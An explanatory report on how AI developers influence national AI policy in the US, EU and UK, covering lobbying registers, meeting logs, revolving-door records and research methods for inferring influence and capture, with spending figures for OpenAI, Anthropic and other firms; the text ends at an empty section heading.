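# Industry Influence on National AI Strategy: What Lobbying and Personnel Records Show in the UK, EU and US

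## What lobbying and personnel records contain

Companies influence national AI strategy when they affect the plans, laws and executive decisions that governments use to promote and regulate artificial intelligence. The companies with the most at stake are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They lobby officials, answer public consultations and sit on advisory bodies, and people move in both directions between jobs at these companies and jobs in government. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union (treated here as one government) all publish records of some of this activity.

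Public lobbying and personnel records contain a good deal about who spent money and who got a meeting. They contain much less about what companies asked for, and nothing about whether those requests changed decisions, so an outsider cannot tell from these records alone whether AI companies write the rules that govern them.

### Access, influence and capture

Access is contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting or a seat on an advisory body, whether or not it changes a decision. Influence is a change in a policy decision that would not have happened without the actor's efforts. Influence is hard to observe because a log can show that a meeting took place, but not what the minister would have done without it.

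Regulatory capture is a narrower idea still. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This excludes bad rules that officials arrived at unaided, which are policy failures, and good rules that a company persuaded them to adopt, which are successful lobbying.

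The public-interest half of the test is a matter of judgement that no register could settle. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals from 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

Scholars also disagree about whether capture makes regulation stricter or weaker. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. In the classic version of his theory, established firms welcome strict rules because these keep newcomers out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this theory to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any technology-specific rules meant to restrain them, and would rather rely on general law. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed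 feared the opposite, weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of those, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The disagreement affects how to read lobbying records, because a US lobbying report names the bill but not the side the company took, so a company that lobbied on a safety bill may have wanted to strengthen it or defeat it.

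Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. They spoke in January and February 2024, when the US, the UK and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on such systems, so their views reflect an early stage of regulation.

Governments have reasons to involve companies in policymaking. Developers know things about how their models are trained and where they fail that officials can hardly learn elsewhere, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable for this reason. Dickinson is far more suspicious of the result but similarly argues that agencies turn to the industry because they lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies alone. However, companies tend to combine technical help with advocacy. A former congressional staffer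 described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. A log entry for such an encounter would not show which part of the testimony had influence.

Lobbying law covers only some of the ways companies influence policy. Direct advocacy, which registers are meant to record, came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms, came up in 15. Companies set the agenda through workshops, voluntary safety commitments that later serve as templates for regulation, and arguments about a race with China. Some of this happens in meetings that a register would record, but much of it does not. The counts show how often experts raised each channel and don't measure how strongly it works.

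### The United States

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires paid lobbyists of the federal government to register and to report every quarter. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid person counts as a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one contact with a covered official and spend at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 for lobbying in a quarter, and a company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026), these thresholds will stand until January 2029.

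These sums are too small to exempt any large developer, so the 20 percent test matters more. The guidance gives the example of a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a Pentagon official. The company must include the cost of the trip in its lobbying total, but it does not list the chief executive as a lobbyist, who spends less than 20 percent of their time lobbying. The same rule applies to an AI company's chief executive who meets senators, so the industry's best-known executives can be absent from its filings.

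The definition of a covered official leaves another gap. It includes members of Congress and their staff, the president, everyone in the president's executive office, and senior political appointees, but generally not career managers in the Senior Executive Service. A company can therefore discuss testing methods with a career manager at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the federal AI risk framework, without making a "lobbying contact" under the Act.

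Each quarterly report, known as an LD-2, is due 20 days after the quarter ends. The filer lists general issue codes, specific issues with any bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. The filer also gives a single dollar figure for all issues together, estimated in good faith to the nearest $10,000. Filers do not have to give dates, the names of the officials contacted, or the client's position.

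The total a company reports must include what it paid to outside lobbying firms. Those firms report the same money in their own filings, so adding up all the filings that mention a company counts some dollars twice. The total must also include the part of the company's trade association dues that the association spends on lobbying. Filers may choose between the Act's definition of lobbying and the definitions in tax law, which also cover lobbying of state and local officials and appeals to the general public. Two developers with identical operations in Washington could therefore properly report different totals.

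*Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, examines a filing for the last quarter of 2024 in which the lobbying firm West Front Strategies reported $60,000 from Microsoft and named three lobbyists. One entry combined artificial intelligence with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the liability of online platforms. Other entries covered antitrust and two patent bills, so an outsider can't tell how much of the $60,000 paid for lobbying on AI. Searching across many filings was also imprecise. Searches for "safety" returned entries on protecting children online as well as on the risks of misaligned AI, and searches for federal preemption, the overriding of state law, mostly returned filings about financial institutions. The official guidance asks for entries from which the public can learn the client's specific issue without outside knowledge, a standard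 that an entry reading "artificial intelligence" meets only loosely.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checks a sample of lobbying reports for accuracy every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 quarterly reports from a population of about 71,500 reports of $5,000 or more. It estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, a higher share than one might expect given that filers need not keep any paperwork. But the audit tests only filed reports. The law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered, or to establish whether a report covered everything its filer did.

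Enforcement is slow. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia received 12,391 referrals for missing reports for filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of these cases. Many of the open cases involve individual lobbyists who have since left the firm that employed them.

### The European Union

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission have shared the EU Transparency Register since July 2021. Three of the officials who run it describe its definition of lobbying in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025). The definition is much wider than the American one, covering any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making, with no minimum share of working time. The exceptions include spontaneous encounters and replies to direct and specific requests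 for facts, data or expertise. The last exception could be large in AI policy, since officials who lack technical knowledge have good reason to ask for it.

Registration is formally voluntary, but the institutions require it for certain activities, and the list of these has grown. Companies declare their yearly lobbying costs, including payments to intermediaries, in bands rather than exact sums. Consultancies declare their revenue from each client. Organisations without commercial interests declare their entire budget and its sources. A company's figure therefore can't be compared directly with a charity's, which covers all of the charity's work and not only lobbying.

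LobbyControl (2026), a German campaign group, found 173 companies and industry associations that declared lobbying budgets of €1 million or more a year. It notes that total corporate spending is higher because its count excludes smaller budgets. The technology sector leads that table with €73 million, according to Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament (MEP), who also objects that the data depend on what registrants choose to disclose and that effective sanctions are lacking. The register's secretariat made 4,441 checks on existing entries in 2024, and it can remove an organisation. Removal now has more serious consequences because senior Commission staff may not meet anyone who is unregistered.

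The EU's rules on publishing meetings go well beyond those of the United States. Commissioners, their personal offices (called cabinets) and all Commission staff in management posts must publish each meeting with a lobbyist, including minutes, within two weeks. The rule took effect in December 2024 and covers more than 1,400 officials (Kergueno, 2026, *Who really has the EU's ear?*). Staff below management level are only advised to check whether the people they meet have registered.

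Kergueno, who works for the campaign group Transparency International EU, counted 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, more than in the whole of the previous five-year term. Most of the increase probably reflects the new duty to publish meetings, so the totals are weak evidence of whether lobbying itself has grown. Each group's share of meetings is safer to compare over time. The Good Lobby (2026), a transparency organisation, cites an analysis of meetings with cabinet members in which individual companies accounted for 40 percent, trade associations 29 percent and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 16 percent. The NGO share was 22 percent in the previous term, and the comparison is reasonable because cabinets already published their meetings then. However, the analysis covers all policy fields, and the shares for AI may differ.

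The Parliament's log is more complete than it used to be, but harder to use. MEPs must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, though they may still meet unregistered ones. Only slightly more than half of MEPs enter organisations under the names in the register, according to Kergueno, so one company can appear under several spellings and a simple search will miss some of its meetings. The log does not cover unscheduled contact. The campaign group Reclaim Finance obtained 16 weeks of data on lobbyists entering the Parliament in late 2025 and found no matching declared meeting for more than 60 percent of the visits by fossil fuel lobbyists, according to The Good Lobby. Some of those visitors may only have attended a public hearing, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on hidden lobbying.

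The register contains very little about the Council, where the member states negotiate and vote on EU laws. Lobbyists must register before they can meet its secretary-general or directors-general, attend thematic briefings or speak at public events. Those officials run the Council's secretariat, while national ministers cast the votes, drawing on work by their diplomats in Brussels. Each member state decides whether to adopt transparency rules for its diplomatic mission there. A developer can lobby in a national capital without appearing in the EU's files.

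### The United Kingdom

Britain records lobbying in a register that lobbyists fill in and in lists that ministers' departments publish. The register covers only consultant lobbyists. Under the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (2025), a business must register if it communicates personally with a minister or permanent secretary (the civil servant who heads a department) about government business, does so for a paying client, and is registered for value added tax. People who lobby for their own employer do not register, so a frontier developer's public affairs team could write to ministers every week without the developer appearing in the register.

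For those it does cover, the law counts even informal communication with a minister, such as a text message or a chance conversation at a party conference. It does not count messages to special advisers, the political appointees who often have influence with the minister. It also does not count a letter that a consultant drafts and the client sends in its own name, as long as the consultant has no visible part in sending it.

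The register provides a quarterly list of clients. The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption (2026) wants lobbyists to report the date, the person lobbied, the subject and the money spent as well, which suggests how little the current entries contain. Doug Chalmers, who chairs the government's new Ethics and Integrity Commission, wrote in July 2026 that the lobbying system fails the principle of openness in Britain's code for public office-holders. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026) quotes the passage.

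The ministerial transparency returns partly make up for this. Every quarter, departments publish their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, giving the date, the organisation and a few words on the purpose. The returns include meetings with a company's in-house lobbyists, so they are far more useful than the register for studying AI developers. Their weakness is in how departments compile them. The Ethics and Integrity Commission asked three campaign groups to examine the returns, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the groups found publication had become more punctual since the last quarter of 2024, but that there was still "enormous room for improvement".

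| Record | What it holds | How soon | Detail | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: LDA quarterly report | Client, lobbyists, issues, bills, chambers and agencies contacted, spending | 20 days after the quarter | One sum for all issues, to the nearest $10,000 | Dates, officials' names, position taken, spending per issue |
| EU: Transparency Register entry | Lobbying costs, policy interests, consultancies' clients | Yearly figures | Cost bands | Spending per law; lobbying of national governments |
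| EU: Commission meetings | Meetings of commissioners, cabinets and managers | Two weeks | Each meeting, with minutes | Staff below management level |
| EU: MEPs' meetings | Scheduled meetings with lobbyists | As members post them | Each meeting; names often inconsistent | Unscheduled contact |
| UK: consultant lobbyist register | Consultancies and their clients | Quarterly | Names only | In-house lobbyists, special advisers, subject, minister, fee |
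| UK: ministerial transparency return | Ministers' meetings with outside organisations | Quarterly, not always on time | Date, organisation, brief purpose | Minutes, requests made, most officials |

### Personnel records

None of the three governments keeps a single public list of people who move between the state and AI companies, so researchers piece the moves together from records kept for other purposes.

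US lobbying reports include some career data. When filers first list a lobbyist for a client, they must disclose any covered government post the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. GAO estimated that about 22 percent of reports may not have done this properly, with a margin of error of nine percentage points. This makes the career data much less reliable than the spending data in the same filings. The requirement also applies only to registered lobbyists, so an official who leaves the White House to run a developer's research partnerships, for example, would not have to report the earlier post there.

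People who move from industry into government appear in different records. Senior US officials file public financial disclosures, which list their assets (in value ranges), their income and their outside positions. Some also receive a conflict-of-interest waiver, which is written permission to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. A waiver is strong evidence that the interest existed and that someone in authority knew of it. It does not show what the official then did, or whether an official without that interest would have acted differently.

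The main British records are letters advising former ministers and senior civil servants on jobs they want to take. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments issued these letters until October 2025, when the government closed it and divided its work among several bodies, including the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) and the Civil Service Commission. The Commission's *Business Appointment Rules* (2026) notes that its head had sent ministers three quarterly updates on the rules by July 2026. Counting moves into AI companies before and after the closure therefore requires combining records from several bodies.

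Membership lists of advisory bodies record more lasting access than a meeting gives. Organisations, and individuals who represent a shared interest, must join the Transparency Register before they can sit on a European Commission expert group. Experts whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity do not have to register, so a search of the register alone will miss some members with industry ties. Government posts that outsiders pay for are even harder to trace, and lobbying registers are not designed to record them. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding or depend on third parties, and that companies can help to fill the gap.

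Professional profiles, chiefly on LinkedIn, supply much of the detail in published accounts of the revolving door. cainhillier used them to look up the three lobbyists in the Microsoft filing. One had worked for the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, another had spent eight years with the former Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell, and the third had spent five years at the Department of Justice. Profiles are quick to search and cover people who appear in no official file. But people write their own profiles and can shorten, embellish or delete them. A count of job moves based on profiles is therefore likely to miss people, especially those who don't want the move noticed.

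## How researchers infer influence from records

An argument that a company changed a policy has four steps: the company spent money on lobbying, it gained access to officials, the outcome matched what it wanted, and its efforts caused that outcome. Lobbying reports and register entries are evidence of spending, while meeting logs and membership lists are evidence of access. To show that the outcome matched, a researcher needs a dated statement of what the company asked for and the policy text before and after. To show that the company caused it, they need good reason to think that officials would have decided differently if the company had not tried to influence them.

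Lobbying money and access to officials do not always lead to influence over policy. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 US policy disputes and compared the resources of the groups involved. On average, business corporations spent about six times as much on lobbying as citizens' groups and had more than twice as many high-level allies, meaning party leaders in Congress or White House officials working for the same outcome. But sides with more high-level allies were not reliably more likely to win. A researcher who looked only at money and contacts would have overestimated how often business got its way.

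### Scoring agreement

Preference attainment measures how close a policy outcome is to what an actor asked for. The researcher draws a scale for one disputed issue and marks each actor's ideal point, the policy that actor would choose. In an invented example, the scale measures the strictness of an AI law, from 0 for no obligations on developers to 100 for the strictest rules anyone has proposed. The draft law is at 70 and the final law is at 40. A developer's ideal point is 10, a member state's is 30 and a campaign group's is 90.

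An actor's score is the distance from its ideal to a baseline, minus the distance from its ideal to the outcome. With the draft as the baseline, the developer starts 60 points away and ends 30 points away, so it scores +30. The member state goes from 40 points away to 10, which also gives +30. The campaigners go from 20 points away to 50, so they score −30.

| Actor | Ideal | Distance to draft (70) | Distance to final law (40) | Score, baseline is the draft | Score, baseline is no law (0) |
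|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 60 | 30 | +30 | −20 |
| Member state | 30 | 40 | 10 | +30 | +20 |
| Campaigners | 90 | 20 | 50 | −30 | +40 |

The developer and the member state have the same score, so nobody can tell from the scores which of them, if either, brought the law down from 70 to 40. The developer's lobbying may have worked, or the government may have wanted a milder law for its own reasons and would have won the same cut without any lobbying. The developer may also have persuaded the government first, in which case the government's ideal of 30 is itself a result of lobbying, and lobbying and government preference are hardly rival explanations.

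The last column of the table uses a different baseline. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, measure success from the reversion point, the situation that would follow if no law passed. If the reversion point is no obligations at all, the developer has lost 20 points and the campaigners have gained 40. A journalist comparing the draft with the final text would report that industry had weakened the law, while a political scientist using the reversion point would report that industry had lost. Both would be correct because they use different baselines, so a claim about who won means little without a stated baseline.

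An actor that wants no law at all already has its ideal outcome at the reversion point, so it can't score above zero however well it lobbies. This was true of 36 percent of the business actors that Dür and colleagues studied, though their main results held when they left those actors out.

The scores also depend on knowing what each actor wanted. Dür and colleagues asked the European Commission officials who had handled each proposal to place the actors on the scale. They then checked 251 placements against written consultation responses and found close agreement. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) worked directly from 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, in which organisations rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 to 5. The paper's model put the typical business at 4.18 and the typical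 NGO at 4.72. Businesses wanted looser rules than NGOs, but still rated most requirements as important.

Those were official submissions, however, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This difference could change a score from negative to positive. If the developer in the example had publicly asked for 40 but privately wanted 10, a researcher who relied on its submission and used the no-law baseline would give it +40 instead of −20.

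### Comparing texts

In text matching, researchers search laws, amendments and speeches for lobbyists' wording or arguments. The simplest method is to compare a company's proposed amendment with the final article and look for shared phrases. A long, unusual phrase that appears in both is good evidence of copying, provided that the company's document is older and the phrase did not come from a third source, such as an international standard. The method works less well when a company asks for a deletion or a higher threshold, because there may be no distinctive phrase to find.

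Software can compare meanings as well as words, and on a much larger scale. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) compared almost 49,000 position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019 in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*. They used one language model to summarise the texts and a second model to turn each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They then tested whether the resulting links between MEPs and lobby groups matched public evidence of contact. Given one pair that had met or retweeted each other and one that had not, the method ranked the connected pair higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for random guessing.

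Two texts can score high for similarity even when they disagree. One speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers between the EU and the US, scored 0.904 out of 1 for similarity with a position paper that opposed it, close to the 0.916 scored by two texts that agreed on pensions. Suresh and colleagues removed matches of this kind by adding another model to filter out contradictions. They stress that even a correct match means only that an MEP and a lobby group probably hold similar views. For example, a Green MEP and an environmental charity may agree on plastic waste without ever having spoken.

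The study also leaves out individual companies, which rarely publish position papers. It excludes amendments that delete whole articles too, because the language model tended to invent content when given so little text. Either gap would keep an AI developer that privately persuaded an MEP to propose deleting an article out of the results.

### Reconstructing a decision

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step from dated documents to test whether an actor caused a change. In the invented example, a researcher would collect the successive drafts to find out when the law fell from 70 to 40, then look for letters, minutes and emails from the weeks before. If the cut came before the developer had contacted anyone, the developer did not cause it by lobbying. If an official told a colleague in writing that the developer's letter was the reason for the cut, that would be strong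 evidence of influence.

Most evidence is weaker than that. Suppose the developer's letter arrived on Monday and the text changed on Friday. The letter could have caused the change, but a demand from the member state on Wednesday would explain the timing equally well. Researchers therefore have to search as hard for evidence of the government's role as for evidence of the company's. Those who start with a company's letters and stop when they find a matching change in the text will tend to give the company too much credit.

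Process tracing's main weakness is that it relies on documents governments do not routinely publish. Researchers get them through freedom of information requests and leaks, often late and with passages blacked out, and a phone call may leave no document. The work is also slow, so researchers can cover only a few decisions and usually pick ones that already look suspicious. A well-documented case can show that a company changed one decision, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. One remedy is to combine methods, as *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, does by pairing data on many legislative proposals with three case studies.

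### Money and success

Famous lobbying victories are a poor guide to lobbying in general. To avoid relying on them, Baumgartner and colleagues used US disclosure reports to draw a random sample of organisations, weighted towards the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

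Baumgartner and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns they studied failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. They measured a group's resources in several ways, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and the number of former officials among its lobbyists. No measure's correlation with success reached 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they compared the opposing sides on each issue, the richer side won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the measure of wealth.

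A campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills shows how well-funded lobbying can fail. Telephone companies paid for it and hired a prominent lobbying firm. Nearly 100 groups supported it, no organised group opposed it, and only two members of the House voted against the bill. The Senate postponed the bill for other priorities, and an attempt to attach it to a spending bill ended in a veto. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

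Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons why money's effect is hard to see, and they do not conclude that money is unimportant. When one side mobilises, its opponents often do the same. Rich and poor groups frequently join the same coalition, so they win or lose together. Most importantly, existing policy reflects decades of lobbying, so a wealthy group may only need to keep things as they are. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about how far money shaped the policies already in place.

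A study of outcomes would also miss some effects of money. One lobbyist complained of an ally in government who voted as the lobbyist wanted, and so would look like a loyal supporter in a voting record, but would not press colleagues to do the same. The lobbyist believed the ally was hoping for donations from business, especially the high-tech industry.

A longer study might also have found more successful campaigns. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that policy had changed on more of the issues after four years than after two. This objection is reasonable, especially when applied to companies that can wait for results.

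These results are compatible with a well-known study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, though the two seem to conflict. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), Gilens and Page recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and 10 industries on more than 2,000 policy questions, and these positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Gilens and Page compared positions with outcomes, while Baumgartner's team compared resources with success. Policy could match what powerful groups want because officials already share their views, whatever the groups spend.

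In the EU, Dür and colleagues found that business did worse than citizens' groups. They scored outcomes on 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, with the reversion point as the baseline. Citizens' groups averaged +25 and business actors −2, and 65 percent of citizens' groups gained from the outcome, compared with 39 percent of business actors. Their explanation is that most of these proposals added regulation, which citizens' groups usually supported, along with the Commission and the Parliament, while business defended the existing rules. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how close each group stood to the Commission, the Parliament and the member states.

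Business did better when fewer people were involved. It was at least as successful as citizens' groups on issues where the Parliament was only consulted and could not block the law, and on issues where interest groups disagreed little. If this pattern holds for AI, companies should find it easier to shape technical standards and guidance than a law that the Parliament debates in public.

Other research on the EU is less favourable to citizens' groups. Heike Klüver's 2013 study, as Dür and colleagues summarise it, found that the type of group made no difference to success. Klüver also found that business could be quite successful in shaping the Commission's plans before publication, a stage that the scores for the 70 proposals do not cover. In their later book, Dür and colleagues conclude that business is no more influential than other interests, which is a weaker claim than saying it does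 worse. None of these studies found that business wins more often overall, but they all predate the lobbying over general-purpose AI.

### Expert interviews

To prove capture, a researcher has to show both influence and harm to the public interest. Wei and colleagues base this two-part test partly on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's 2013 chapter on detecting and measuring capture. Applying the test to the invented example requires placing the public interest on the same scale. If it lies at 80, the fall from 70 to 40 did harm. If it lies at 35, the fall improved the law, so even conclusive evidence that the developer caused it would not prove capture.

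Because so much lobbying happens in private, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who follow it closely. The 17 interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and were mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were with congressional staffers, one of them former. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible mechanisms of influence, invited them to add others and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

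Experts raised academic capture, in which companies steer research through funding and access to computing power, in 10 interviews, more than any other channel except agenda-setting and direct advocacy. Information management, which usually means withholding facts that officials need, came up in nine. As an example, one expert said OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The status of technology executives and experts came up in seven interviews, as did influence over the media. Only one expert mentioned deliberate delay, citing the bodies that write AI standards.

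The interviews are most useful for finding channels that official records miss. Several experts described private dinners and social events, and one said that some of the dinners they had attended stretched the limits on gifts. Experts can overrate what they happen to see, though, and a printed list may prompt them to mention things they would not have thought of. The sample was small and not random, and few interviewees had been present when officials made decisions. The same caution also applies to most interviewees' view that industry had not yet captured US policy.

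### Counting tactics in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms that they believe enable capture, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two team members then independently labelled the same 100 news articles and settled their disagreements by discussion.

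The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. The most common categories were influence over research and public debate, and evasion of the law. They also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. Sixteen articles contained the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 described rules as red tape.

The labels involved a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. Through discussion, the team corrected simple mistakes and clarified some definitions, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

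The choice of articles affected the results even more. The team took 25 articles from a collection that researchers had chosen for their focus on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent. These differences reflect how the team found the articles and provide very little evidence of how much companies lobby. The team also kept only Reuters reports whose headlines contained certain words, including "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies, which probably increased the share of stories about companies accused of breaking the law.

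Many of the 249 instances are not influence on policy. A company that ignores copyright law counts as evasion, even if no official changes a rule as a result. Other instances are statements, such as complaints about unfair regulation, that may have persuaded nobody. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which needs much more support than the article counts can provide.

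A sample of news articles can show that a reliable outlet has reported a tactic, and it can help other researchers decide what to look for. It can't show how common the tactic is, because journalists prefer unusual events to routine ones, a problem that Baumgartner and colleagues also raise about reporting on lobbying. It also can't establish a trend. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two to about three around the Paris summit of early 2025, which could be because companies changed their behaviour or because Reuters had different events to cover. To estimate how often companies succeed, researchers would need to sample policy decisions instead of news stories, including decisions that companies lost.

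## US federal lobbying reports

In mid-2022, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a federal lobbyist, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. Four years later, each was spending more than $1 million a quarter on lobbying. The reports they file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act record this spending more often and more exactly than anything the EU or Britain publishes. They are much less useful for finding out what the money was for.

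### Spending since 2023

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, the year it hired its first in-house lobbyist. By mid-2024 it also had 15 lobbyists on contract, including the former senator Norm Coleman, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to the website PowerMap (2026), OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000 in 2023. Each company spent about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than that in the first half of 2026.

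The table compares them with four older technology companies. Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they already had large lobbying operations in 2023.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Whole of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.92m | $3.0m | $1.20m |
| Anthropic | $1.0m | $3.1m | $1.97m |
| Nvidia | $1.9m | $4.9m | $1.25m |
| Microsoft | $2.0m | $9.4m | $2.69m |
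| Google | $3.6m | $13.1m | $3.57m |
| Meta | $5.8m | $26.3m | $5.99m |

Most of the quarterly figures come from three Axios news reports: *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The yearly totals for the four older companies come from another DeepLearning.AI article, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and OpenAI's from a Particle.news summary, *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

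Lobbying spending has grown much faster at the two younger developers than at the established companies. Anthropic spent $150,000 in the second quarter of 2024 (Axios, 2024) and 13 times as much in the same quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending rose from $460,000 to $1.2 million over the same two years. Meta's rose about 16 percent in three years, from $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023 (Axios, 2023) to $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026).

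Percentages can exaggerate growth in small budgets, however. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put the one-year rise in Anthropic's first-quarter spending at 344 percent. The increase was about $1.2 million, roughly as much as Meta's spending fell between the first and second quarters of 2026.

The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

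### One filing, line by line

OpenAI's five-page *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. It lists OpenAI's operating company as both the registrant (line 1) and the client (line 7), so this is the company's own report, not one from a firm it hired. The only sum of money in the document is $890,000 in lobbying expenses (line 13). A representative signed the report on 20 January 2026, the legal deadline.

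The substance takes up three pages, one for each general issue code that OpenAI selected.

| Issue code | Specific issues (line 16) | Bodies contacted (line 17) | Lobbyists (line 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Senate, House, White House | 4 |
| Copyright | Artificial intelligence, copyright | Senate, House | 2 |
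| Science and technology | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Senate, House, White House, Commerce, Labor | 4 |

The same four people account for all ten lobbyist entries. The report names no bills. It shows that two of the four lobbyists worked on copyright and that OpenAI contacted the Department of Labor about something related to technology, but not what OpenAI wanted from Congress or the department.

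The filing also doesn't show how much of the $890,000 OpenAI spent on any one issue, such as copyright. Splitting the total equally between the three issue codes gives copyright about $297,000. Splitting it by lobbyist entries, two of the ten being on the copyright page, gives $178,000. Neither method has any basis in the filing, since a single meeting could have covered every topic listed.

The sum spent on AI is just as uncertain. Three of the ten topics on line 16 concern artificial intelligence, and a proportional share of the $890,000 would be $267,000. But OpenAI is an AI company, and its lobbyists are presumably also discussing AI when they discuss cloud computing or cybersecurity, so a researcher could equally well count the full amount. Counting everything for Microsoft, which also lobbies on tax and software patents, would clearly overstate its spending on AI.

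Filers can choose to give more detail. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) uses seven issue codes and names 14 bills, including the GUARD Act, the Chip Security Act and the annual defence authorisation bill. It also lists a federal rule on AI exports. But the descriptions are rarely more specific than "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", and Anthropic does not say in any of them whether it wanted a bill to pass.

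Successive reports show how a company's priorities change. Anthropic's first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) used three issue codes and named only a handful of bills. It listed military procurement, supply chain risk and "Acceptable Use Policy", the subjects of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It listed contacts only with the two chambers of Congress and the White House, not the Pentagon, possibly because executives and lawyers, rather than registered lobbyists, handled that dispute.

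The second-quarter report added the Commerce and Treasury departments. Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, Axios reported. Because the lobbying report doesn't date individual contacts, it can't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Commerce before the decision or only afterwards, to try to reverse it.

### Why published totals differ

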